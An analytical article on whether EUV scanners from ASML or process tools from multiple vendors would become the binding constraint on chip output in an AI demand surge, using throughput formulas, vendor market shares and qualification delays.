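# Many process-tool makers versus one EUV scanner maker: which chip equipment would run short first in an AI demand surge

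## What a chip factory buys and who makes it

Chipmakers build computer chips in layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are usually 300 millimetres across. They buy almost all of the specialised machines in their factories from a small group of toolmakers, at prices from a few million dollars to several hundred million each. When demand for chips exceeds what existing factories can produce, as demand for AI chips has, chipmakers can increase supply only as fast as the toolmakers deliver new machines.

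ASML, a Dutch company, makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner in the world. A scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and chipmakers use EUV scanners for the finest patterns. Most of the other machines in a chip factory come from several competing firms, but a factory needs far more of them. If demand for AI computing grew explosively, a shortage of one kind of machine could limit chip output, and it isn't obvious which kind that would be. Several firms expanding at once might increase production faster than one firm with one supply chain, but they might also all end up waiting for the same part.

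### One layer, from film to measurement

Making a layer of wiring starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator over the whole wafer. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. Physical vapour deposition knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they land on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition builds the film in cycles that each add a fraction of a nanometre, which is slow but coats the inside of deep, narrow holes evenly. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both from California, and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the largest sellers of deposition tools. ASM International, a Dutch firm separate from ASML, specialises in tools for atomic layer deposition.

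Next the wafer enters a track, a machine that spins a light-sensitive liquid called resist across the surface and bakes it. Tokyo Electron sells most of the world's tracks. Lam is trying to supply this step with Aether, a resist that is applied dry. Lam Research's *Lam and imec Expand Collaboration to Advance Manufacturability of Next-Gen 3D Integration* describes joint work on Aether with imec, a Belgian research centre.

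Then comes the scanner. It sends light by way of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for this layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. It prints one small rectangle, moves the wafer along, and prints the next. How fine a pattern it can print depends on the wavelength of the light (λ) and on the numerical aperture of the optics (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light they take in:

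half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can push down to 0.25 at best with a single exposure. Leading factories use two main kinds of scanner:

- Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. The formula then gives a floor of about 36 nanometres.
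- EUV scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss makes. With the standard NA of 0.33 the floor is about 10 nanometres, and a newer "high-NA" model at 0.55 brings it down to about 6.

A leading factory uses EUV scanners for the tightest layers and DUV scanners for most of the rest. A chipmaker can also get below the 36-nanometre limit with immersion scanners alone, by splitting a pattern over several exposures or by using extra films and etches to multiply the lines. This takes more passes through deposition and etch tools, so those tools can partly substitute for EUV scanners.

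ASML has no competitor in EUV and only a weak one, Nikon of Japan, in immersion DUV. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) assumed that ASML held most of the market for 193-nanometre machines even after what it called rapid improvement at Nikon.

After the exposure, the wafer returns to the track, where a developer liquid washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil. A metrology tool then usually checks the stencil's line width and its alignment with the layer below. If either is off, the factory can strip the resist and start again, as long as it hasn't yet etched the wafer.

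An etch tool cuts the pattern into the film with plasma, an electrically charged gas that removes whatever the resist leaves uncovered. Toolmakers build different etchers for insulators ("dielectric" etch) and for silicon and metals ("conductor" etch). Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials also lead in etch. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors in July 2026 that the company had more than 40,000 conductor-etch chambers installed worldwide, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Etching happens inside a chamber, and one machine usually has several, so the number of machines is much smaller.

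Cleaning tools then remove the resist and the debris. SCREEN of Japan is the biggest specialist, and its competitors include Tokyo Electron and Lam. For a wiring layer, the factory next lines the new trenches with a barrier film, fills them with copper in a plating bath and polishes the surface flat, often with machines from Applied Materials or Ebara of Japan.

The last step is metrology and inspection, which measures features and looks for defects without changing the wafer. KLA, also based in California, leads this field, and Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech and ASML sell some of the machines. The wafer then goes back to the start for its next layer, and a leading-edge chip needs dozens of these rounds.

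An equipment class is all the machines that do one job in this loop, such as EUV scanners or dielectric etchers. Process tools are the machines that change the wafer by any means other than exposure, chiefly deposition and etch. The set of firms that make chip equipment changes very little from year to year. In TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the five largest (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA) were the same as in 2024. In DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?*, Elena Barbarini of the market research firm Yole Group adds two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, which are growing quickly but mainly inside China.

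### Where the money goes

The industry calls the machines that process wafers, and the yearly spending on them, wafer fab equipment (WFE). Patterning had the largest share of the market in 2024, at more than 26%, according to Yole figures in DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion by 2030 for equipment and services*. Deposition came next with more than 20%, and etch and cleaning together also had more than 20%. That left at most about a third for everything else, including metrology and inspection, polishing, and the automation that carries wafers around the factory.

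The scanners' share must be lower than the patterning figure, because the patterning category in Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* also includes resist processing and the machines that write masks.

In Lam's July call, Archer said that the share of WFE going to the kinds of machine Lam sells was heading for the high 30s in percent, faster than the company had planned in 2025. That roughly fits Yole's shares of more than 20% each for deposition and etch, since Lam doesn't compete for every step. Archer attributed the increase to chips being built upward. Taller transistors and deeper memory stacks need more deposition and etch per wafer, regardless of the number of exposures.

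The split also depends heavily on what a factory makes. Patel and Ahmad call the percentage of equipment cost that goes to lithography tools "lithography intensity". In 2022 they put it at 10% to 12% for NAND, the flash memory in storage drives, and thought it might fall below 10% later in the decade. NAND makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, which is deposition and etch work. A storage boom therefore greatly increases demand for tools from Lam and Tokyo Electron but only slightly increases demand for ASML's, while a processor boom increases demand for tools from all three.

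These shares don't measure scarcity, since lacking one cheap polishing machine can reduce a factory's output just as surely as lacking a scanner. Toolmakers also sell more than new machines. Lam Research (2026) reported $6.72 billion in revenue for the June quarter, of which $2.47 billion came from service, spare parts, upgrades and equipment for older kinds of chip. Some of that spending increases the output of machines that chipmakers already own.

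### How big the surge is

SEMI, the industry's trade association, publishes the most widely used forecast. In July 2026, SEMI (2026) forecast that worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment would rise 23.2% that year to $165.9 billion and reach $229.5 billion in 2028. Deliveries were already growing at about that rate. In September, SEMI (2026) reported that second-quarter equipment billings were 23% higher than a year before.

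Lam forecast steeper growth on its October call, with WFE spending in the mid-$150 billions for 2026 and above $200 billion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026).

Lam's $200 billion and SEMI's $229.5 billion totals cover different equipment. Lam's covers only WFE, while SEMI's also includes machines that test finished chips ($15.3 billion in 2026) and machines that assemble and package them ($6.7 billion). SEMI's own WFE figure, which counts wafer processing, mask equipment and fab facilities equipment, is a closer match for Lam's.

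| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip equipment, SEMI | about 135 | 165.9 | not given | 229.5 |
| WFE only, SEMI | 116.9 | 143.9 | about 175 | 200 |
| WFE only, Lam's estimate in EconoTimes | not given | mid-150s | above 200 | not given |

(The 2025 total and the 2027 WFE figure follow from SEMI's stated growth rates.)

Lam's WFE figure for 2026 is about $10 billion above SEMI's, which may reflect a different definition, three more months of orders, or both. The two differ more on how fast WFE will grow. Lam expects it to pass $200 billion in 2027, a year earlier than SEMI does, which implies growth of nearly 30% in one year, compared with SEMI's 21.8%.

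Both outlooks have risen quickly, so a parts factory planned around the late-2025 forecasts would have been too small. At the end of 2025, SEMI expected total equipment sales of $156 billion in 2027; by July, its forecast for 2026 was already higher. On the July call, Lam raised its own 2026 estimate from $140 billion to the low $150 billions.

Memory accounts for much of the rise. SEMI expected spending on equipment for DRAM, the working memory that sits beside AI processors, to grow 39% in 2026, against 18.9% for processors and other logic. Lam expected DRAM spending to grow fastest in 2027 as well. AI investment is raising demand for many types of equipment, including lithography, deposition, etch, polishing, metrology and wafer bonding, according to Yole Group's *Market Monitor*.

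Growth measured in dollars somewhat overstates growth in the number of machines, because prices are rising too. Lam's finance chief listed "pricing actions" among the reasons for the company's highest gross margin in 20 years. Growth of 20% to 30% a year is fast for heavy industry but still slow compared with the explosive case, in which chipmakers would want to double their capacity every year or two.

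### The case for scanners as the limit

A common view is that EUV scanners would run out first. Barbarini's article calls them "a structural bottleneck" and says that the whole plan for advanced chips depends on ASML's deliveries. To get from "ASML is alone" to "scanners run out first", though, the argument needs five premises:

1. **Needing more process tools than scanners is no handicap in itself.** A factory that doubles its output must double every class of machine. The makers of a class that sells in the thousands already have plants and suppliers to match, so the growth rate matters and the count doesn't.
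2. **Vendors within a class can replace one another.** When Lam cannot deliver enough etchers, a chipmaker buys from Tokyo Electron or Applied Materials.
3. **The vendors can expand without competing for the same parts.** If they all depended on one maker of vacuum valves, three vendors would be able to grow no faster than one.
4. **Second-tier tools can fill the gaps.** A machine from a vendor that leading chipmakers don't usually choose still does the step, if perhaps more slowly or with more defects.
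5. **ASML's supply chain cannot grow as fast.** ASML plans to build more scanners every year, but no other firm can add to its output of the EUV kind, and some of its own suppliers are just as hard to replace.

These points would imply that scanners are the binding class, meaning the class whose shortage limits the factory's output. Adding more of any other machine would not increase that output.

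Whether scanners would run short first depends on how fast ASML can increase output compared with the makers of process tools. Slow growth at ASML would not be enough to show this, because the supply of process tools might grow more slowly still. Scanners could still run short first even if chipmakers find it hard to swap one etcher for another, as long as the supply of etchers grows faster. Process tools also include many classes of equipment. SEMI's monthly statistics divide chip equipment into more than 22 segments, and chipmakers divide it more finely than that. A factory needs every class, so scanners would run short first only if their supply grew more slowly than that of every other class.

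Two rival views hold that something other than the finished machines would run short first. *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪* (俊熹, 2026), an article on doubled delivery times, argues that it would be parts. The toolmakers have the money and the will to expand, but the few firms that make their precision valves, flow controllers and ceramics need two to three years to add capacity. The other view is that it would be factory space, since a chipmaker needs a finished cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) before it can install new machines. Archer described customers as timing their orders to fill such space as it opens.

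By October, EconoTimes' account of Lam's outlook included both limits. A toolmaker has an obvious reason to blame buildings and parts suppliers before its own assembly lines. Still, Lam's sales in the September quarter were 54% higher than a year earlier. Even after allowing for higher prices and more service work, growth that large seems unlikely if Lam could no longer increase production.

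## How many machines of each kind a wafer needs

The case for scanners as the limit began with the premise that needing thousands of process tools, and far fewer scanners, is no handicap in itself. Testing it means converting wafers into machines. The unit of work is the pass, one trip of one wafer through one machine for one step. For any equipment class:

machines needed = (wafers per year × passes per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × fraction of time running × 8,760)

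The first bracket is the work the class of machines has to do in a year. The second is the work one machine can do in a year, which has 8,760 hours. A machine that handles 100 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 788,000 passes a year. The resulting number of machines is a minimum, because chipmakers buy some spare capacity so that one breakdown doesn't stop the line.

### EUV scanners for one gigawatt

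In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel did this calculation for a one-gigawatt data centre running on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Patel founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and co-wrote the 2022 estimate of lithography intensity.

The chips for one gigawatt take about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing process.) A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them on an EUV scanner, so the 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel assumed that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

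2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) = 3.4 scanners

Patel rounds this to three and a half scanners. They take a year to do the work for one gigawatt, and can do it for another gigawatt the next year. He estimates that they cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the whole data centre. Their price is unlikely to deter buyers because it is under 3% of the total.

Patel's totals also imply about five EUV passes for each DRAM wafer, since the 5 nm wafers would account for only 120,000 passes even if each took 20. DRAM makes up nearly three quarters of the wafers needed for the gigawatt but well under half of the EUV passes.

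The weakest number in the calculation is the 75 wafers an hour. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives 220 for the NXE:3800E, its current standard-NA model, 37% more than the previous model, the NXE:3600D. Output in real factories has been much lower than such ratings. Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, used ASML's running total of wafers exposed at customers' sites to estimate that the average scanner exposed 904 wafers a day in late 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. Chen had only five data points and filled the gaps with a fitted curve, so the quarterly figures are rough. But scanners of that period had reported speeds of 120 to 180 wafers an hour, and the roughness of the curve wouldn't explain such a large difference.

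Putting each figure into the formula gives very different answers:

| Assumed output of one scanner | Passes per year | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E at its rating (220 an hour), running 90% of the time | 1.73 million | 1.2 |
| NXE:3600D at its rating (160 an hour), running 90% of the time | 1.26 million | 1.6 |
| Patel's assumption (75 an hour), running 90% of the time | 0.59 million | 3.4 |
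| Average in late 2022, from Chen (904 a day) | 0.33 million | 6.1 |

Part of the gap comes from the dose, the amount of light energy that the resist receives per square centimetre. Paul van Gerven notes that the ratings of 160 and 220 wafers an hour both assume a dose of 30 millijoules. A chipmaker can choose a higher dose to print fine features more reliably, but each wafer then needs a longer exposure. ASML rated an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules and 135 at 30, or about 21 and 27 seconds per wafer. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose, moving and aligning the wafer takes about 10 seconds of each cycle, and the machine would slow to 75 wafers an hour at just under 70 millijoules.

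Dose is a less convincing explanation for the newest machines. An NXE:3800E would need a dose of at least 88 millijoules to slow down that much, even if it spent no time moving wafers. Chen mentions doses above 100 millijoules as a possibility but points out that they would go against the work done to reach the published speeds.

Time when scanners aren't exposing production wafers probably explains the rest of the gap. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported average availability of about 75% in 2019, or 85% for customers who put off ASML's updates, and Chen cites later reports of more than 90%. But an available scanner may be waiting for wafers or exposing test wafers for the next generation of chips. In Chen's scenarios, scanners expose at least 120 wafers an hour when working but are idle more than 60% of the time.

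Patel said he left out throughput improvements for simplicity. His figure of 75 makes sense as an average over old and new machines with some lost time, and it already assumes nearly 80% more output per scanner than Chen found for 2022. A factory full of new scanners averaging 130 wafers an hour would need fewer than two per gigawatt. Three and a half scanners per gigawatt is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the real number could be much higher or lower.

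### The same sum for etch

The inputs for etch here are illustrative: round numbers that show the scale, not measurements from a factory. Take only the 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic. With 70 rounds of lithography, most of them followed by an etch and some by several, 100 etch passes per wafer is a plausible guess. Suppose that one chamber handles 15 wafers an hour and runs 85% of the time:

(55,000 × 100) ÷ (15 × 0.85 × 8,760) = 49 chambers

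At five chambers per machine, that is about ten etchers. On Patel's assumptions, the same wafers need 1.9 EUV scanners, so each scanner requires about 5 etchers, or 26 etch chambers. Both ratios would double if each etch took twice as long.

Processing time gives another rough estimate, this one for all the machines together. On a semiconductor forum, in *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded subtracted waiting time from published figures of one to two days per mask layer and got 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer. Factories usually move wafers in boxes of 25, so 55,000 wafers fill 2,200 boxes. Over 70 layers, those boxes spend between 0.8 million and 2.5 million hours a year inside machines. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year puts 90 to 280 boxes inside machines at any moment. If each machine works on one box at a time, the factory needs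 at least that many machines, of which about two would be EUV scanners.

The estimate is crude, because some furnaces take several boxes at once and a forum post is weak evidence. The times are at least plausible, since 70 layers at one to two days each would take 70 to 140 days, and ASML says turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

### Tool counts in a real factory

According to *Semiconductor Fabs I*, a single factory has hundreds to thousands of tools. CEEDI's environmental inspection report, *华润微电子 12 吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2023), gives an exact total of 321 production machines for a China Resources Microelectronics line in Chongqing. The line makes power chips on 300-millimetre wafers and can process 30,000 wafers a month, each of which goes through about 25 rounds of lithography. The line's 90 nm technology is some twenty years behind the leading edge and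 needs no EUV.

CEEDI's public version leaves the table of machines by class blank. The text mentions one class, epitaxy tools, which grow crystalline silicon by deposition. The owner had planned 12 and installed 8. By the formula, eight scanners would be enough for the line's 9 million exposures a year, assuming an illustrative 150 wafers an hour and 90% running time. The line would then have about 40 other machines for each scanner.

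The owner planned 264 machines and ended up with 321, an increase of more than a fifth, while the capacity stayed at 30,000 wafers a month. CEEDI attributed the additions to process testing and changes in purchasing plans. At the inspection, with 90% of the machines in place, the line was producing 25,000 wafers a month. The total number of machines therefore gives little idea of how much a factory can make, let alone which class of machine limits its output.

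### Growth in need against growth in supply

Suppose chipmakers raise wafer output by 10% a year and never retire a machine. Each year they would buy a tenth as many machines of each kind as they already have. Patel estimates that the world has 250 to 300 EUV scanners, so they would buy up to 30. Lam has more than 40,000 conductor etch chambers installed, so they would buy at least 4,000 of those. If they then raised growth to 20% a year, they would need up to 60 scanners and at least 8,000 chambers.

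Both orders have doubled, and the etch vendors' existing plants already make the first 4,000 chambers. Increasing the number of wafers multiplies the need for every class of machine by the same factor, so it cannot make one class scarcer than another.

The other terms in the formula can. Need for a class rises with the number of passes per wafer and falls as each machine gets faster:

growth in machines needed ≈ growth in wafers + growth in passes per wafer − growth in throughput

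In a hypothetical case, wafer output rises by 20%. EUV passes per wafer rise by 5% and the average scanner gets 10% faster, so chipmakers need about 15% more scanners. Etch passes per wafer rise by 10% and etchers get no faster, so chipmakers need about 32% more etchers. If ASML could expand the stock of scanners by 15% and etch vendors could expand the stock of etchers by 25%, etchers would run short first, even though their supply grew faster.

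Chipmakers also have some choice over how many passes each wafer needs. Intel found that a high-NA scanner could replace three exposures with one, according to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*. At ASML's rated speeds of 175 wafers an hour for the high-NA machine and 220 for the standard one, that cuts scanner time for the layer by nearly 60%. It also removes some of the deposition and etch that the extra exposures required. Splitting a pattern over several immersion exposures has the opposite effect.

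So the first premise is right about growth with an unchanged mix of chips. The number of machines still matters in two smaller ways. More machines take up more cleanroom floor, which is a constraint when finished factory space is scarce. Also, a line with two scanners can't add less than 50% to its scanner capacity, while a line with 50 etch chambers can add etch capacity 2% at a time. Neither effect is large enough to determine which class of machine would limit the industry as a whole, but a change in the mix of chips could be.

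### How the product changes the count

Lithography's share of cost is a rough guide to how much each kind of chip depends on scanners. Patel says lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip. His much lower estimate for NAND, made with Ahmad, is a share of equipment cost, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is too wide for that difference to explain. ASML describes both advanced logic and DRAM as more lithography-intensive than NAND.

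SemiAnalysis used the revenues of the big toolmakers to estimate lithography's share of front-end equipment sales at about 22%. It accused ASML, which has an interest in a high figure, of consistently overstating that share. The estimate fits Yole's somewhat higher share for patterning, a broader category.

| Product | EUV passes per wafer | Lithography's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 20 (Patel) | about 30% of chip cost (Patel) |
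| DRAM | about 5 (implied by Patel's totals) | higher than NAND (ASML) |
| 3D NAND | none | 10% to 12% of equipment cost (Patel and Ahmad) |

Newer processors use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. To build the stack, a factory grows alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches out the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps by atomic layer deposition. Nearly all of these steps use process tools. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Model*, a commercial forecast of equipment demand, treats the switch to these transistors as changing the tools needed per wafer. It does the same for backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the underside of the chip.

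Scanner work per wafer is rising too. ASML said at its press conference on fourth-quarter 2025 results that its main customers were using more EUV layers. For logic, then, scanner work and process-tool work are both growing faster than the number of wafers, and it's hard to say which is growing more without step counts for successive generations.

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips connected vertically through the silicon. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* estimates that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, rising towards four times with the HBM4 generation. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore needs more time on every kind of machine in a DRAM factory, as well as extra etching, plating and bonding for the vertical connections.

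More memory per processor would shift demand towards process tools. If the chips in Patel's gigawatt carried 50% more memory, they would need 85,000 more DRAM wafers. Total wafers would rise by 37%, but EUV passes would rise by only a little over 20%, because each DRAM wafer needs so few of them. If a DRAM wafer needs about as many etch passes as a logic wafer, which is a guess, the need for etchers would rise by 37% too.

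**Advanced packaging.** Makers of AI chips mount processors and HBM side by side on a base layer with its own fine wiring. Making that layer takes deposition, etch, plating and lithography, but its features are far too coarse to need EUV. In 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner for this work, the XT:260. It uses 365-nanometre light, and ASML says it is up to four times as productive as existing machines. Growth in packaging therefore increases the need for scanners, but not for EUV scanners.

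**3D NAND.** Flash memory has moved furthest from relying on the scanner. A factory deposits a tall stack of alternating films and then etches deep holes through all of it, so one pattern serves every layer of cells. Each added layer makes the holes deeper, which slows the etchers. The number of etch passes may stay the same, but each chamber processes fewer wafers per hour, so the formula gives a higher chamber count. Patel and Ahmad saw only two developments that would increase the need for lithography much: putting the memory cells and the control circuits on separate wafers, and building the stack in more sections, known as decks.

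ASML expects the world's factories to add capacity for an average of 780,000 wafer starts a month each year from 2025 to 2030, with more of it in advanced logic and DRAM and less in NAND than it had previously expected. That shift would raise demand for scanners relative to other tools. But NAND makers were expanding again by the end of 2025 as AI companies bought more storage. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* lists logic and DRAM as the uses of its main EUV scanner. A surge that included storage would therefore give etch and deposition vendors a large group of extra customers that ASML's EUV business would not have.

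## What having several vendors does for supply

The second premise of the argument that scanners are the limit was that vendors within a class can replace one another. How much it helps to have several vendors depends on whether their machines are substitutes (either could do the same step) or complements (every wafer needs both).

### Adding up and taking the smallest

The capacities of substitutes add up:

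capacity of a class = vendor A's passes per year + vendor B's passes per year + …

Effective capacity is the number of good passes the machines complete in a year, after allowing for their speed and downtime.

Different classes are complements, because a wafer that skips a step is scrap. The scarcest class therefore sets the output:

factory output = smallest value of (capacity of the class ÷ passes per wafer)

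Suppose a chipmaker is equipping a new factory with whatever the vendors can deliver this year. The numbers here are invented.

| Class | Capacity delivered (million passes a year) | Passes per wafer | Enough for (wafers a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners, one vendor | 2.0 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Etchers, three vendors | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 | 100 | 120,000 |
| Inspection tools, one vendor | 4.4 | 40 | 110,000 |

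The factory makes 100,000 wafers a year, limited by its scanners. If all three etch vendors doubled their deliveries, there would be enough etchers for 240,000 wafers, but the factory would still make 100,000. Doubling the scanners would raise output by only 10%, because inspection tools would then limit it to 110,000.

Having three etch vendors provides some protection if one fails to deliver. If the smallest delivered nothing, the other two could support 100,000 wafers. If the largest delivered nothing, output would fall to 60,000 wafers unless the other two could make up the difference.

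Passes add up across vendors, but growth rates don't. A class grows at the average of its vendors' rates, weighted by their shares:

growth of a class = (A's share × A's growth) + (B's share × B's growth) + …

Having several vendors helps because when one expands too slowly, the others can make up for it. If three etch vendors each expand by 20%, the supply of etch tools grows by 20%, as it would with a single vendor. Yole Group's *Tokyo Electron takes aim at NAND etching leader Lam Research* gives an analyst's estimate that Lam had roughly half of the etch market in 2022 and Tokyo Electron about a quarter. With those shares, if Lam could grow by only 10%, its competitors would have to grow by 30% for the total to grow by 20%, which is hard but possible. No other company makes EUV scanners, so if ASML grows by only 10%, the supply of new scanners does too.

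### One class, several steps

One vendor can cover another's shortfall only if its machines can do the same step, and two firms that both sell etchers may not compete for the same step. The clearest case is the deep etch for the memory holes in 3D NAND. *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes holes 70 times deeper than they are wide. Each hole must stay round and even from top to bottom because the memory cells form along its wall.

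Lam had 100% of the market for etching holes in NAND in 2023, according to the Yole Group article. A NAND maker short of hole etchers could not have bought them from Tokyo Electron, even though Tokyo Electron had a quarter of the overall etch market. Much of Tokyo Electron's strength is in other kinds of etching. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Reportedly Raises FY26 CapEx 48% to Record High* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for a cumulative ¥500 billion in sales of etchers for the connections in DRAM by fiscal 2030.

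Lam is in the same position at a different step. Gate-all-around transistors need an isotropic etch, which removes material in all directions, including sideways between the silicon sheets. Tokyo Electron has 100% of that market, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026). Tokyo Electron commissioned that research, so its description of the company's position may be flattering.

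The adding-up rule therefore applies only to machines that can do the same step, and the smallest-class rule applies to each step separately. "Etchers" is too broad a class for either rule, because a factory could have plenty of etchers overall and still lack the ones that cut the holes in memory chips.

### The tool of record

Even when two vendors' machines could do the same step, a factory may be able to use only the model that the chipmaker has qualified for it, by showing that the model works reliably and yields good chips. This model is called the tool of record. Switching to another model means qualifying it from the start.

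Chipmakers are cautious about this because hundreds of steps affect one another. A very slight difference in a film can cause a defect many steps later, and even the length of a cooling hose can matter. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which every factory reproduced the development factory's process and equipment. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later the whole company, recalls announcing the policy to 21 senior manufacturing executives. When one asked whether they would get to vote, Barrett agreed but said he had 22 votes.

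The policy came from experience. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed Intel's 1-micrometre generation and concluded that uncontrolled engineering changes could limit output while a new process was moving into production. Small changes also had to go through a formal procedure, and Fong's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, follows one proposed change through it. Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*, from a much later annual report, still describes transferring new processes identically to each factory.

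In DQIndia, Barbarini estimates that qualifying another supplier usually takes 6 to 18 months. A chipmaker won't switch until the new machine has matched the old one on performance, uptime and defects. That delay is a minor problem in an ordinary upswing. In the explosive case, where chipmakers double capacity every year, they would need 1.4 times as many machines after 6 months and 2.8 times as many after 18. A vendor that starts qualifying when the surge begins would miss the first part of it but could still help if the surge lasted several years.

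A new vendor can take longer to enter a difficult step. Tokyo Electron announced its own etcher for the holes in memory chips in June 2023, and its chief executive expected customers to adopt it in two to three years. The tool works at very low temperatures, and the company says it etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking to go subzero* reports that SK hynix tested it by sending wafers to Tokyo Electron, while Samsung brought in a demonstration machine. In March 2026, Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* described the tool as arriving from that year, in a step where the company had previously had no sales.

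So the second vendor took about three years to get from announcement to market, and it is far behind Lam. StorageNewsletter reports that NAND makers were already using more than 7,500 Lam chambers for this sort of etch, nearly 1,000 of them low-temperature. Still, Lam's monopoly attracted a challenger that already knew how to build etchers and sold to the same customers, while no firm is in a comparable position in EUV.

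### How dependent other steps are on one vendor

**Resist coating and developing.** Tokyo Electron dominates this step nearly as much as ASML dominates EUV. Factories normally connect a track directly to each scanner, so a missing track can leave a far more expensive machine idle. The main challenger is Lam's dry resist, Aether. SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* treats it as part of a multibillion-dollar contest over EUV resist and the machines that handle it, and Lam Research's *Coming Soon to a Computer Near You* promotes it for 2 nm chips. But dry resist requires different chemistry as well as a different machine, so a chipmaker couldn't simply use it to replace missing tracks on a layer qualified with liquid resist.

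**Wafer inspection.** Estimates of KLA's share vary with the definition of the market. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) gives it 73.8% of metrology and inspection in 2025, with Applied Materials next at 9.8%. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA at about 60%. A shortage of inspection tools would limit output less than a shortage of exposure or etch tools, because factories check only a sample of wafers at many steps. A factory short of inspection tools can keep running by checking one wafer in ten instead of one in five, though it would find problems later and scrap more chips.

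**EUV mask inspection.** A mask defect is especially harmful because the scanner repeats it in every rectangle it prints. Chipmakers wanted "actinic" inspection, which uses the same 13.5 nm light as the scanner to find the defects that would print. Lasertec (2025), a Japanese company, says it launched the first such system for patterned EUV masks in 2019, and it released a faster model for chip factories in October 2025. According to Hutcheson's *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem*, KLA had led mask inspection for four decades but chose not to build an actinic system. Around 2022, Hutcheson wrote that orders for Lasertec's machines already stretched into the following year.

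Fortune (2024) described Lasertec as having a near-monopoly in EUV inspection. This is true of actinic inspection, but KLA sells other machines that inspect EUV masks. Global Market Insights puts the two firms' combined share of EUV mask inspection at 93.3% in 2025. As an alternative, KLA proposed printing the mask's pattern on a wafer and inspecting the wafer. This would presumably take time on an EUV scanner, so a shortage of Lasertec's machines could reduce scanner capacity.

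Atomic layer deposition is closer to the premise of several competing vendors. SemiAnalysis lists Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and ASM International as sellers of these tools, mostly ones that process one wafer per chamber. If a chipmaker has qualified two of these vendors for the same step, it can move orders from one to the other without waiting. But SemiAnalysis also describes a narrower market for tools that process many wafers at once, in which Kokusai Electric, another Japanese firm, has about 70% and Tokyo Electron has most of the rest.

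One way to compare these cases is to ask what would happen if the leading vendor stopped growing. For the class to grow by 20% anyway, its competitors would have to grow by 20% divided by their combined share:

| Class or step | Leader's share | Growth competitors would need | Source for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All etch | Lam, about 50% | 40% | Yole Group |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA, 60% to 74% | 50% to 76% | Henry Fund, 24/7 Wall St. |
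| Batch atomic layer deposition | Kokusai, about 70% | 67% | SemiAnalysis |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, 91% | 222% | Envalith |
| Deep memory-hole etch | Lam, 100% in 2023 | no competitor | Yole Group |
| Isotropic etch for gate-all-around | Tokyo Electron, 100% | no competitor | Envalith |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that chipmakers have already qualified the competitors' machines. Even so, the required growth looks manageable within a year only for etch as a whole, and that category is too broad to be very informative. For the steps lower in the table, the supply of process tools depends on how fast one company can expand, as it does for EUV scanners.

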